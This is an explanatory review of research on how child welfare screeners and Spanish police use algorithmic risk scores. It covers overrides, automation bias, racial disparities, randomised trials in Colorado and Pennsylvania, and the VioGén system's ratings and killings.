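The results also don't show that anyone noticed an error. A worker who decided from the file and paid little attention to the score would produce the same pattern as one who saw a 9, thought it absurd and overrode it. The score did have some influence, but it was modest and therefore easy to correct. Cheng and Chouldechova found that, for referrals that were otherwise alike, each extra point was associated with an increase of about 0.8 percentage points in the chance of an investigation, or 15 percentage points between a score of 1 and a score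 of 20.

### Original records and experience

De-Arteaga and colleagues credit, in particular, workers' access to the caller's account and the original records, which let them look up the correct entry when the model received a zero. They also credit experience, since many workers had learned to read those records before the tool existed.

The effect of showing workers only a number, with no explanation, is less certain. A list of the data behind each score might have exposed the fault within weeks. But it might also have persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the records themselves, and they would then have seen only the same false zeros that the model used.

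The importance of prior experience is the easiest of these ideas to test, because staff turnover is high. If screeners needed experience from before the tool to correct wrong scores, they would correct fewer of them as people who had only ever worked with a score replaced those who had worked without one. Cheng and Chouldechova compared 11 senior screeners, who had handled at least 300 referrals both before and after the tool was introduced, with 16 junior screeners who had started afterwards and 49 temporary screeners.

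Junior screeners followed the score slightly more closely than seniors did. Each extra point on the score was associated with a rise of about 1.1 percentage points in juniors' chance of recommending an investigation, compared with 0.8 for seniors. But juniors corrected scores that were too low just as well. Outside the default cases, a score that was too low was associated with a rise in investigations of 15 percentage points for juniors and 14 for both seniors and temporary staff, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

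This is reassuring about individual newcomers, but less so about an office where nobody has worked without a score. The junior screeners had at most about two years on the job during the fault, and they worked in an open room with experienced colleagues and supervisors. Kawakami and colleagues found that screeners there discussed difficult referrals with each other all the time, although the official procedure assigns each referral to one screener and one supervisor. A newcomer's good correction may therefore have come from a colleague.

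Discussion may help elsewhere too. In the Colorado experiment, Grimon and Mills found that teams with access to the score talked more about matters the tool does not cover.

### Reasons for overriding

A missing database entry is easy to correct because the right entry exists, but often the fact that matters is not in any database. About five years after the tool's launch, Kawakami and colleagues studied how workers handle such cases. They spent about 37 hours in the Allegheny office, observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors.

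Workers said they overrode scores mainly because of the details of the allegation and the family's situation. In one case the score seemed high because the records included the child's father, but the screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. Staff saw no other sign of immediate danger and closed the report. In another case staff investigated despite a low score because the caller had described worrying behaviour by a relative who was visiting the child, and the tool had no record of the visit.

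They also considered why a person was calling. Several thought that repeated reports from separated parents, or from callers who misunderstood another culture, had pushed up the scores of children who were safe. One supervisor gave the example of a teenager whose only reported problem was truancy but whose family's history produced a high score.

In other cases, workers overrode the score because they were concerned with immediate safety, while the score predicts risk over two years. One screener objected that the agency's involvement raises the chance of removal, since only the agency can remove a child.

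These accounts show that workers can catch errors no database would reveal, but not how often workers miss them. A worker can also be confident and wrong about a family, for example by dismissing a report of real abuse because it came from a parent in a custody dispute.

Some overrides also rested on guesses about the model. The county had deliberately told workers little about how it worked, for fear that they would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted. Workers taught themselves by betting on what a score would be, or by running a referral twice, with and without one relative. Many of their guesses were right, but one screener said that allegations had no effect on the score and then watched it rise when she added two. Workers also believed that more people on a report always meant a higher score. More parents or alleged perpetrators did raise it, but more children lowered the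 estimate for each child, although using the highest score among the children tends to offset this. A worker who dismisses a high score because the family is large may therefore be ignoring a valid warning.

### Pressure to agree

Workers also followed scores they thought were wrong. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff had overridden the high-risk default, and several workers believed there was an unspoken limit on overrides. One said that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Overriding the default also required a written explanation, which the tool's designers had intended to prompt reflection. Workers found writing it tedious, and some agreed with the score to avoid doing so.

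The explanations were also meant to serve as feedback on the model. Workers said they usually heard nothing back or received a reply explaining why the score had been right, and some had stopped trying to give feedback. This is a loss, because workers who see odd scores every day are well placed to notice a fault. One supervisor had seen a score fall from 14 to 7 on a second run, although nothing in the referral had changed.

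Supervisors also faced pressure to close referrals, because caseworkers complained about having to investigate reports that looked trivial. The researchers watched one supervisor close a referral with a score of 13 partly to spare the caseworkers. This kind of override is about workload and has little to do with whether the score was right.

Workers may not accurately report how much the score influences them. One screener told the researchers that the score had never changed her recommendation. They then saw her switch from closing a report to investigating it after a high score appeared, although the score was too low to make investigation the default. All four supervisors and some of the screeners said they used the score when they were unsure, and one relied on it more when in a hurry.

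Workers also believed they disagreed with the tool less than they once had. The data on the fault come from the tool's first two years, so they may overstate how often workers corrected scores later. No comparable measure exists for the later period because the fault that made it possible was gone.

### Overrides and racial gaps

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) found that workers' decisions in Allegheny produced less racial disparity than a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more. The county has never used such a policy and says it will not, but critics fear that budget cuts could one day lead to it. Agencies sometimes worry about the opposite, that workers will override scores in ways that hurt Black families, as some American judges appear to have done with bail scores.

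The county then told the researchers that their data contained errors and sent a corrected set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran everything in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. These are the corrected shares of children investigated:

| | Black children | White children | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
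| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Score alone (imaginary) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

So workers prevented the score from widening the gap, but the gap was hardly smaller than before the tool existed. The comparison slightly overstates the workers' effect, because the hypothetical policy would investigate more children of both races. The later version of the study by De-Arteaga and colleagues avoids this by holding the total number of investigations fixed. Following the score alone would then have meant investigating 66% of referrals involving Black children and 51% of the others, a gap of 15 points. With workers deciding, the gap was 9 points, the same as before the tool.

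De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers responded to the score in much the same way whatever the child's race, and that the reduction in racial disparity came from the other facts they considered. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (GroupLens, 2022), a summary by one of the researchers, describes a worker who checked criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse and saw no relevance in a prison term that had ended ten years earlier. If old records of this kind are more common among Black families, discounting them narrows the gap without anyone intending it.

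The fault also affected the evidence about racial bias in workers' decisions. Staff investigated Black children more often than white children with the same displayed score. Cheng and Chouldechova found that this difference nearly disappeared once they allowed for errors in the scores, which were more often too high for white children and more often too low for Black children. De-Arteaga and colleagues, using different statistical controls, still found that staff were more likely to investigate referrals involving Black children at the same recalculated score, both before and after the tool was introduced. It therefore remains unsettled whether workers treat equally risky families equally.

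A smaller gap is also not always better, because if more children in one group are in danger, equal rates of investigation would leave more of them unprotected. It therefore matters whether the overrides were right. The first analysis suggested that overrides made decisions less accurate, since the score alone was right for 51.0% of children and workers with the score for 46.5%. With the corrected data, the score alone was right for 48.4% and workers with the score for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate. They added that the measure suits the model better than the workers, who are not trying to predict a removal two years away.

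## Whether children fare better when workers see a score

Predicting removals is a poor test of workers' decisions, so some researchers have studied what happens to children afterwards. This requires two similar groups of families, with workers seeing the score for only one group, and ideally a record of harm from outside the agency. Grimon and Mills had both in their experiment in Larimer County, Colorado, which makes it the best evidence so far.

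### The Larimer County trial

In Larimer, teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to go through new reports. One person read out the caller's account, others looked up the family's history, and the team had to agree on whether to investigate. During the trial, from November 2020 to March 2022, they could also look up each report in the scoring software, which showed a score from 1 to 20 for about half of the families, chosen at random, and no score for the rest. Teams did not have to look, and no score triggered a default decision. They recorded the score in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where one was available.

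The software assigned a household to a group the first time someone reported it and kept it there if more reports followed. The sample included 4,681 children from 2,832 reports. Grimon and Mills tracked the children in statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after the report so that medical care arranged by an investigator would not count as harm. They had chosen in advance six kinds of hospital visit that earlier research had linked to maltreatment. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists register trials, has an entry for this trial from August 2020.

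The p-value in the table is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the score had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Kind of hospital visit | Average per child without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority (emergency, urgent or trauma) | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
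| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Substance use or exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |

The fall in injuries amounts to about three fewer admissions for every 100 children. Earlier versions of the paper reported a fall of 29% instead of 21%. The February 2026 version leaves out 544 children whose reports went to overflow meetings that never used the tool.

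None of the six results is significant on its own, but all of them are in the direction of less harm. Grimon and Mills averaged them into a "harm index", which was 0.05 standard deviations lower when teams could see the score (p = 0.046). Children who entered foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than other children, about nine times that difference.

The researchers had registered the six parts of the index but not how to combine them. Most of the alternatives they tried gave similar results. The simplest, which counts each relevant hospital visit once, showed 13% fewer visits, with a p-value of 0.10. The evidence for a benefit is therefore decent but not strong. Even if the true effect equals the estimate, a second trial of the same size would have only about a 50% chance of reaching significance.

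The effect also seems to depend on very few children. When workers saw the score, about 0.6% of children ended up in the worst 1% of the whole sample on the harm index, compared with 1.5% when they did not. The difference is roughly 20 children, and if each of them would otherwise have been about six standard deviations above the average, they would account for the entire change in the index. A tool like this is meant to prevent a few very bad outcomes, but an estimate that depends on 20 children is fragile, and this comparison was not part of the registered plan. The paper's cost calculation depends on the same children. It compares $1.25 million in public savings, from 20 fewer maltreated children, with about $280,000 for the tool over two years. Grimon and Mills acknowledge that many of the children may already have been victims, which would reduce the savings.

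Two checks support the result. For 11% of the children assigned to the score group, workers tried to look up the score but the software temporarily could not show it, and these children fared about as well as those in the control group. Total hospital visits also did not fall significantly, so families in the score group do not appear to have been avoiding hospitals.

### How the score could help without workers following it

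Teams investigated about 30% of reports whether or not they could see the score, and seeing it did not make them investigate high-scoring children more often. Any benefit from the score must therefore have come about in another way. Grimon and Mills argue that seeing the score led teams to investigate different children, who were in greater danger because of factors the score did not include.

There are two main pieces of evidence for this. Among children whose reports the teams closed, those in the score group later had a harm index 0.06 standard deviations lower than those in the control group. Nobody had investigated these children, so the difference, though only marginally significant, suggests that teams with the score were better at recognising who could safely be left alone. In the homes that investigators did visit, they found an injury in about 11% of the children in the score group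 and 6% in the control group. This second result is more convincing because the investigators worked without the score and their findings do not depend on hospital data.

The proposed explanation is that the score summed up a family's history quickly, which freed the team to think about the present. A team that sees a 17 might ask what has changed since the last investigation instead of spending that time piecing together the old files. The discussion notes fit this explanation. With the score, teams were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody arrangements (p = 0.059) and 4.3 points more likely to use words about timing, such as "new" or "prior" (p = 0.039). Nearly all of the benefit was in harder cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

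These changes in the notes are small, and they cannot show that the extra discussion led to better choices. Grimon and Mills say they cannot rule out that a simple reminder to consider the family's history would have worked as well as a score. A third group of teams, given only the reminder, would have tested this.

The size of the effect is also a little surprising. Suppose the score shifted a third of the investigations to different children, or about 230 children in the score group. To account for the whole fall in injury admissions, these children would have to avoid an average of about 0.34 admissions each, twice as many as a typical control child had. That could happen if they were among the most frequently injured children in the county and the visits protected them well, but it is a lot to expect from an investigation. The true effect may be smaller than the estimate.

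### Comparing the team with the model alone

Grimon and Mills conclude that workers and the model together do better than either would alone. The trial directly tested only the comparison with workers alone, since it had no group of families for whom the model alone decided. Grimon and Mills used the control group's records to estimate what would have happened in such a group.

Grimon and Mills ranked the children in the control group by score and imagined a rule that would have had the top 30% investigated. Where the workers had made the same decision as the rule, they used the child's actual outcome. Where workers had investigated a child the rule would have passed over, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation, which favours the model. Nobody knows how an investigation would have affected the children whom the rule would have selected but the workers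 had not, so they tried a range of possible benefits.

Over the realistic part of this range, children in the real score group suffered less harm on average than they would have under the imagined rule, but chance could explain the difference. The rule was also a fairly weak comparison, since it ignores what the caller said and no agency would propose using it. The trial therefore gives experimental evidence that workers do better with a score than without one, but the claim that they do better than the model alone is a plausible estimate.

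A second calculation is closer to a choice that agencies face, which is whether to make investigation the default at the highest scores. In the control group, children with a score of 20 whose reports the teams had closed later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. In the score group, such children were only 0.1 standard deviations above average (p = 0.070 for the difference). A default would apparently have found endangered children whom teams missed without the score, but would have added little when teams could see the score.

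### Other trials and comparisons

The second large trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny saw a risk score alongside the usual records for a random group of cases. When supervisors saw scores, the children with the highest ones were more likely to enter foster care or receive services, little changed for the others, and later reports of maltreatment fell.

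Results elsewhere in Colorado were less encouraging. Douglas County began a year-long randomised trial of a similar tool in February 2019, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid* page. Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman, who evaluated it, estimated that the score cut the time spent on each report by about 5% and made teams slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases. They could not tell whether children fared better. The pandemic disrupted the trial, and because the county randomised by team and day, a family reported twice could be in both groups.

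Recordings of the Douglas meetings help explain the small effects. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts covering 207 reports, some of which came with a score. They found only two decisions that a score had changed. In one, a team was about to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details, but decided to investigate after seeing a score of 16. In the other, after seeing a score of 20, a team decided not to set aside a report of sexual abuse just because the child already had an open case.

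Otherwise, workers welcomed scores that matched their view and explained away those that did not. They found middling scores useless. One said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." The Douglas teams were told to discuss the report and reach an initial view before looking at the score, whereas the Larimer teams looked at it before they deliberated. This could be why the score influenced the discussion in Larimer but rarely in Douglas, although the counties also differed in other ways, such as how well workers understood the tool.

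Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States where a technical limitation meant that only morning teams could see the score. They used about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, each covering one child on one report. They conclude that the score made teams somewhat less likely to investigate low-risk children, and more likely to choose an informal assessment over a formal investigation when they did act. They found no such effect for higher-risk reports, and the changes faded after the first months.

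This evidence is weaker than the number of observations suggests. The county's data do not show which reports went to morning or afternoon teams before the tool arrived, so nobody can check whether the two already differed. After the launch, morning teams took up 48% of their reports and afternoon teams 37%, although the average score was 11 in both. The sessions also received somewhat different kinds of report. The comparison after the launch covers only 12,243 observations. An effect of a few percentage points is hard to separate from an 11-percentage-point difference that may have nothing to do with the score.

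Other agencies use a model later, during an investigation. Eiermann (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, matched more than a million investigations from before and after 121 counties adopted such tools. After adoption, investigators confirmed maltreatment about 1% less often overall, but more often among high-risk children, many of whom came from families on public assistance. The tools did not reduce the chance that an agency would confirm maltreatment again later, and their effects varied by county.

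Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback, the most widely used of these tools, flags high-risk investigations so that a reviewer can check them and coach the investigator. *Examining the effects of the Eckerd rapid safety feedback process* (2022) compared flagged children across one state who received this review with others who received the usual service. The review did not reduce severe repeat maltreatment within 12 months (odds ratio 1.05, where 1 means no effect and anything higher means more maltreatment). The paper suggests that maltreatment up to a year later may be too distant an outcome for a better investigation to change. This is possible, but the process was meant to prevent such maltreatment.

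### Why high scores changed some decisions and not others

The studies disagree most visibly about what happens at high scores.

| Study | Decision that the score informed | Effect at high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Grimon and Mills (Larimer) | Whether to investigate | No more investigations |
| Eiermann and colleagues (Douglas) | Whether to investigate | Two changed decisions found in the transcripts |
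| Haim and Vaithianathan (western county) | Whether and how to investigate | No clear effect |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues (Allegheny) | Whether to investigate, with a default at the top | More investigations |
| Baron and colleagues (Northampton) | Which cases need closer scrutiny | More foster placements and services |
| Eiermann (121 counties) | The outcome of an investigation | More confirmed maltreatment |

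High scores made little difference when screening teams received them only as extra information. They made more difference when they came with a default or an extra review, or when staff used them on cases already open.

Larimer's circumstances suggest some reasons. State law requires teams to decide whether to investigate based on the current allegation, which the score does not use. If a caller reports something that is not legally maltreatment, the team cannot investigate, even if the family has a long history. Also, 30% of the Larimer children with the highest score had been through an investigation in the previous year, so another one might have added little.

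A supervisor in Northampton has more freedom when deciding where to look more closely. In StateScoop's *Why don’t more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*, Baron says the tool prompts supervisors and workers to pay particular attention to a family without prescribing what to do. They can give extra attention to the families with the highest scores, which may uncover reasons for services or a placement. But none of the studies tested these explanations against each other.

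The Larimer score apparently reduced harm without changing decisions about the highest-scoring cases, so how much a tool changes those decisions is a poor measure of its value. In Northampton, the score's value depends on whether the additional children who went into foster care needed to be there.

### What foster placements and repeat reports can measure

Foster placement is an ambiguous outcome for a trial. A rise may mean that staff found children in danger whom they would otherwise have missed, or that seeing a high score made them more willing to separate families. The Northampton model predicts removal within two years, so if showing a high score leads to more removals, the model will appear more accurate whether or not those removals were right. An agency that retrains the model on these cases would build the effect into the next version. To avoid this, it could check the model's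 accuracy on cases where nobody saw the score.

A fall in repeat reports is more encouraging, and it would be hard to explain if the additional intervention in Northampton had been useless. But children in foster care no longer live with the parents who were being reported, so some of the fall may be a direct result of the placements. Families who have been investigated may also avoid the teachers and doctors who make most reports.

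In Larimer, repeat reports fell by about 5% when workers saw the score, but the change was not statistically significant. Reports from the police, who are relatively reliable, fell by 12.5% (p = 0.20), while those from schools rose by 7.6% (p = 0.47). Both changes could easily be due to chance. Grimon and Mills regard repeat reports as a noisy measure and trust the hospital data more. That is reasonable, but then the fall in Northampton deserves the same caution. The Larimer trial was also much too small to detect a realistic change in removals, so finding none does not contradict the Northampton result.

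Haim and Vaithianathan's results vary with the comparison used. In one of their tables, 45% of children were reported again within about two years when teams used the tool, compared with 49% when they didn't. In another, based on a smaller sample, the rate was higher with the tool, at 56% compared with 51%. Teams chose when to consult the score and may have done so more often for families they were worried about, so neither table is strong evidence of the tool's effect.

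Policy changes can mislead in the same way. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023) found fewer new episodes within 180 days after the county brought in a later version of its tool. Over the same period, the share of investigated neglect reports that led to services fell by 8 percentage points. The share also fell for abuse reports, which the county must investigate whatever the score, so the evaluators thought other changes in policy and practice explained at least part of the drop. Those changes could also have affected the number of new episodes.

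### Effects on racial gaps

Most studies of these models in use suggest that they narrow racial gaps. Critics have long feared that the models would widen the gaps, since they learn from the records of a system that already investigates Black families more often.

The largest body of evidence comes from Allegheny, where more than half of reports involve a Black child. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that before the tool was introduced, a report about a Black child was 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than one about a white child, and 6 points more likely when the scores were the same. After the tool was introduced, the overall gap shrank by 3.3 points and the gap at equal scores by 3.1. Most of the change was among high-risk reports, where investigation is often the default and workers therefore have less room to treat similar families differently.

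The gap in removals within three months also fell, by about 1.7 points, or 48%. For this outcome, Rittenhouse and colleagues could also use the mandatory investigations of abuse reports as a control group, and the results were similar with and without it. The 2023 version of their paper put the reduction at 73%, as the Allegheny County Department of Human Services reported in its research summary. That figure covered only reports the county had investigated, which may be why it was higher.

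Earlier analyses by Stapleton and colleagues and by De-Arteaga and colleagues found little or no narrowing of the gap in investigations. Their data and methods differ from those of Rittenhouse and colleagues, whose records run to the end of 2020 and so include the later versions of the tool. It seems safe to say that the tool did not widen the gap in Allegheny, but how much it narrowed the gap is less certain.

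NCCPR (2019), a campaign group that opposes these models, accepted an early evaluation's finding that Allegheny's tool had reduced racial disparities in one type of decision, but objected to how this had happened. The general point is a good one, because an agency can equalise its rates by investigating more white families rather than fewer Black ones. Rittenhouse and colleagues partly answer it with their finding that false positives and false negatives both fell for Black and for white children, so the smaller gap does not seem to have come from worse decisions about either group. However, they judged errors by whether a removal followed, so any bias in removals would also bias this test.

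The reported effects on racial disparities in Larimer are large but based on very few children. Only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some of the groups that Grimon and Mills compared had as few as 23 children. Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-average score than a non-Black child with a similar score. This gap largely disappeared when teams could see the score.

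The score also appeared to reduce gaps in children's health between racial, ethnic, sex and income groups by 50% to 80%, but none of these reductions was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result for the four gaps taken together, which Grimon and Mills traced to an error in how their statistical software handled the test. Allegheny's research summary, which used an earlier version, lists a 56% reduction in the Black–white gap in injury hospitalisations without a margin of error.

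Human review seems to have mattered for fairness in Larimer as well as in Allegheny. Grimon and Mills estimate that investigating strictly by score would have led to significantly more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children than workers chose on their own, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm for those children.

Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps in Northampton. Across Eiermann's 121 counties, confirmed maltreatment became less common among Black and Hispanic children and did not change significantly among white children. The findings on poverty are less favourable. Besides the rise Eiermann found among poor children, Haim and Vaithianathan cite work by Parker and colleagues (2022) in which models led to more investigations of poorer families in some counties and smaller disparities in others. Models that rely on past contact with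 public agencies could plausibly treat Black families more consistently and still direct more attention to poor families.

### Who built the tools

Many of these studies involve the people who built the models. Vaithianathan and her colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics developed the tools in Allegheny, Douglas and Larimer. She is an author of two of the studies here, and Putnam-Hornstein, her co-developer in Allegheny, is an author of one. Grimon and Mills did not build the Larimer tool, but its developers ran the randomisation and supplied the scores, and the trial is part of a research programme that Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein lead. It is unclear whether Baron or his co-authors helped to develop the Northampton tool, which he called "our model" in the StateScoop interview. Eiermann and colleagues did not help to develop the Douglas tool.

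Researchers with closer ties to the developers tend to report more favourable results, but this is not a reason to dismiss their findings. Developers are often the only people with access to the scores, and Vaithianathan herself published a study that found small and fading effects. The Larimer trial also guarded against bias by using random assignment, registered outcomes and hospital records that the developers did not control. However, no research team unconnected to the tool has yet repeated the trial in a county large enough to show whether the fall in injuries was real.

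## How police officers use domestic violence risk scores

Teams in Larimer and Douglas could look at the score and then decide for themselves. Spanish police have less freedom, because the risk level that VioGén produces sets the minimum protection a woman receives. The system began in July 2007 and covers violence against women by current or former male partners everywhere in Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country. The interior ministry counted 106,992 active cases at the end of October 2026, according to *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección* (Elia, 2026).

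Nobody appears to have tested VioGén in a randomised trial like Larimer's. The evidence comes mostly from official statistics, reviews of killings and journalism, all of which need careful reading.

### From the interview to the protective measures

Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) sets out the current procedure, which starts when police learn of a possible offence, even if the woman makes no complaint. An officer looks for earlier cases involving her or the man, interviews her and tries to check her account against other sources, such as witnesses, relatives, documents and the man himself.

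The officer, never the woman, then answers yes, no or don't know to each risk indicator on a form. In 2022 the form had 35 questions, according to a New York Times investigation that The Star republished. They included whether the man had used a weapon, whether his attacks or threats had worsened in the past six months, and whether she had told him she wanted to leave. Police must complete the form before she leaves the station, but have up to 72 hours to correct it before sending the file to the court.

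The software turns the answers into one of four risk levels, giving some answers more weight than others. The weights and cut-offs do not change automatically as new cases come in. Each level has compulsory measures, which build on those of the level below.

| Level | Active cases, October 2026 | Main measures added at this level | Next reassessment within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 89,541 (83.7%) | Emergency numbers, safety advice, contact by phone or in person | 90 days, or 60 with a court order in force |
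| Medium | 16,405 (15.3%) | Interview in person, occasional patrols near her home, work and children's school | 30 days |
| High | 1,026 (1.0%) | Frequent random checks on the man's movements, request to prosecutors for a tracking device | 7 days |
| Extreme | 20 (0.02%) | Permanent police protection for her, intensive surveillance of him | 72 hours |

Officers do reassessments with a second form, designed to detect changes over time. If the risk level is above low, they do the first reassessment after the court's initial ruling on protection and no more than 15 days after the original assessment. If the man attacks again or breaches a court order, police use the first form again.

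After either form, an officer who has noticed something the questions do not cover can raise the risk level but cannot lower it. The level can fall only when the answers to a later form produce a lower one. Spain's override rule therefore favours false positives over missed victims. An officer who distrusts a "low" rating can act at once, but one who thinks a "high" rating rests on a mistaken complaint must still provide the measures it requires until the next reassessment.

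### What changed in 2025

The government announced an overhaul, VioGén 2, in January 2025, and the new protocol took effect on 30 June. Its most visible change was to abolish the lowest of the five risk levels, "no apreciado", which meant that police had found no particular risk. According to the Ministerio de Igualdad, women at that level had received the same police measures as anyone else who reports a crime, with a review every three months and protection if they needed it. The interior ministry says it dropped the label because some of these women later suffered serious attacks.

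The change seems to have moved few women into the levels that bring patrols. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reported that about 85% of active cases were rated as little risk in November 2024 (presumably the two lowest levels combined). In October 2026, 83.7% were in the single low level. Women who would once have had the bottom rating probably get more contact and advice now, but most still don't get regular surveillance.

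The overhaul also required police to enter more information and made it easier for agencies to share what they know. Officers now draw up a personal safety plan with the woman and tell her what her risk level is and the main reasons for it. Telling her is a real change if officers do it, because victims interviewed by The New York Times in 2024 rarely knew that an algorithm had played a part in their case.

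Victoria Rosell, a judge and former government delegate on gender violence, thought the system could be more accurate if it also drew on health and education records. That might have helped where neighbours or teachers knew more than the police, though it would also spread information a woman may have wanted to keep private.

### Killings after low ratings

The New York Times found risk ratings for 98 women in a Spanish judicial agency's reports on killings between 2010 and 2022. VioGén had rated 55 of them (56%) at negligible or low risk. The interior ministry declined to release the ratings of all 247 women killed after an assessment since 2007. It objected that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and that in others the killer was a different partner from the one police had assessed.

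Women with one of the two lowest ratings accounted for 56% of the killings, but about 83% of active cases when the newspaper investigated in 2024. If the ratings had carried no information, the two shares should have been about the same. On these figures, women rated medium or above were killed almost four times as often, relative to their numbers, as women rated lower. The comparison is rough because the killings happened in earlier years. It may also understate the difference, because police protection could have prevented some killings at the higher levels.

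The ratings did identify women in more danger, but the group of women who got the least protection was so large that most of the deaths occurred in it.

The same pattern appears for less extreme violence. According to the ministry, about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported being harmed again. The rate rises with the risk level, as it should, but Spain then had about 76,000 active cases at these two levels, so these rates would mean that roughly 6,000 to 11,000 women were harmed again. The true figure is presumably higher, since not every woman goes back to the police.

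### What 95% agreement can show

Officials told The New York Times that police kept VioGén's risk level about 95% of the time. Susana Pavlou, who co-wrote a European Union report on the system, argued that VioGén relieves officers of the responsibility to assess what a victim needs. The Eticas Foundation, which audited VioGén externally in 2022, also worried that officers were mostly approving the software's result.

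They may be right, but the 95% agreement rate alone cannot show it, because officers may have reached the same view as the software independently. Several features of VioGén would produce high agreement even among conscientious officers. The current protocol lets officers raise a risk level but not lower it. If that rule applied when officials measured the 95%, the figure includes every case in which an officer thought the level too high. Officers also answer the questions that determine the level, so an officer who is worried about a woman may choose the answer to a doubtful question that raises her level, and the records will then show no override. The protocol also lets officers add measures beyond the compulsory ones, so they can send a patrol past the home of a woman rated at low risk without changing her level.

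Workload also discourages officers from raising a victim's risk level. A police union said that in some places one officer deals with more than 100 victims. Raising a level there means promising visits that nobody has time to make, so an officer might keep a level that he or she thinks is too low.

Strictly, an officer shows automation bias only if they had information that the score was wrong. In Lobna Hemid's case, the main failure seems to have been that police did not collect such information. In January 2022 her husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack, and VioGén rated her at low risk. He killed her seven weeks later. Neighbours who had heard her screams told The New York Times that police had not interviewed them. Police had also not spoken to staff at her children's school, who had seen signs of trouble. An officer who rejected the score would therefore have had little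 other information to act on.

Stefany González Escarraman went to the police near Seville in 2016 after her husband punched and choked her. Officers interviewed her for about five hours, and the software rated her risk "negligible", the lowest level. The officers kept that rating despite having a detailed account of a serious attack, which looks much more like automation bias. But this is one case, and it came to attention because her husband killed her about a month later. Nobody has counted the cases in which officers kept an equally surprising rating and no further violence followed.

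Better evidence would not be hard to collect. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI affects people's decisions, suggests that people state their own decision before they see the computer's. If officers recorded a risk level first, the ministry could see how often they changed it to match the computer's and whether they were right to do so. It could also check whether the 5% of women whose level officers raised went on to suffer more violence than other women with the same original rating. If so, the officers were seeing a risk that the form did not capture. The ministry probably already has the data for this second test, but it has not released comprehensive data on how well the system works.

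### Why killings defeat prediction

Killings by partners or former partners are hard for software to predict, mainly because they are rare. In Spain, by 2024, partners or former partners had killed 247 of the roughly 814,000 women whom police had assessed, or 0.03%. A hypothetical tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity for these killings, far better than any model described so far, would flag about 222 of the women who were killed, but also about 81,000 who were not.

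| | Later killed | Not killed |
|---|---|---|
| Tool marks her | 222 | 81,375 |
| Tool does not mark her | 25 | 732,378 |

The tool would wrongly flag about 366 women for each one it flagged correctly. Its specificity would have to be about 99.75%, with the same sensitivity, for even one in ten flagged women to be a true case.

The base rate in this example is too low, because more than 247 women would have died if police had not protected some of them. If protection prevented half of the killings, the tool would still make about 183 false positives for each true positive. A forecast covering only the next few months would have a lower base rate and a worse ratio.

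Such a tool could still be useful. If it flagged a woman, her estimated chance of being killed would rise from about 1 in 3,300 to 1 in 367. That could easily justify taking away the man's guns or phoning her every week. Permanent police protection for 81,597 women would be much harder to justify, even spread over seventeen years. For comparison, Spain had 20 women at the extreme risk level in October 2026.

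The ministry likewise told The New York Times that killings were too rare to predict accurately. This is a fair response to the criticism that a good system would have foreseen each death, but it does not justify a "negligible" rating for a woman whose husband has just choked her. The rating is also supposed to reflect the chance of another assault, and assaults are far more common than killings.

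A police score also can't help women who are unknown to the police. Of the 990 women killed by a partner or former partner between 2007 and 2024, 743 had no VioGén rating because nobody had reported the violence. The proportion was similar in 2026, when 34 of the 47 women killed up to 23 November had made no earlier complaint.

### Whether VioGén reduced repeat attacks

The ministry's main evidence for the system is that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of gender violence cases to about 15% since 2007. The ministry calls VioGén's contribution to reducing violence an "incontestable fact". Juan José López Ossorio, a ministry psychologist who helped create the system, believes there would be more killings without it.

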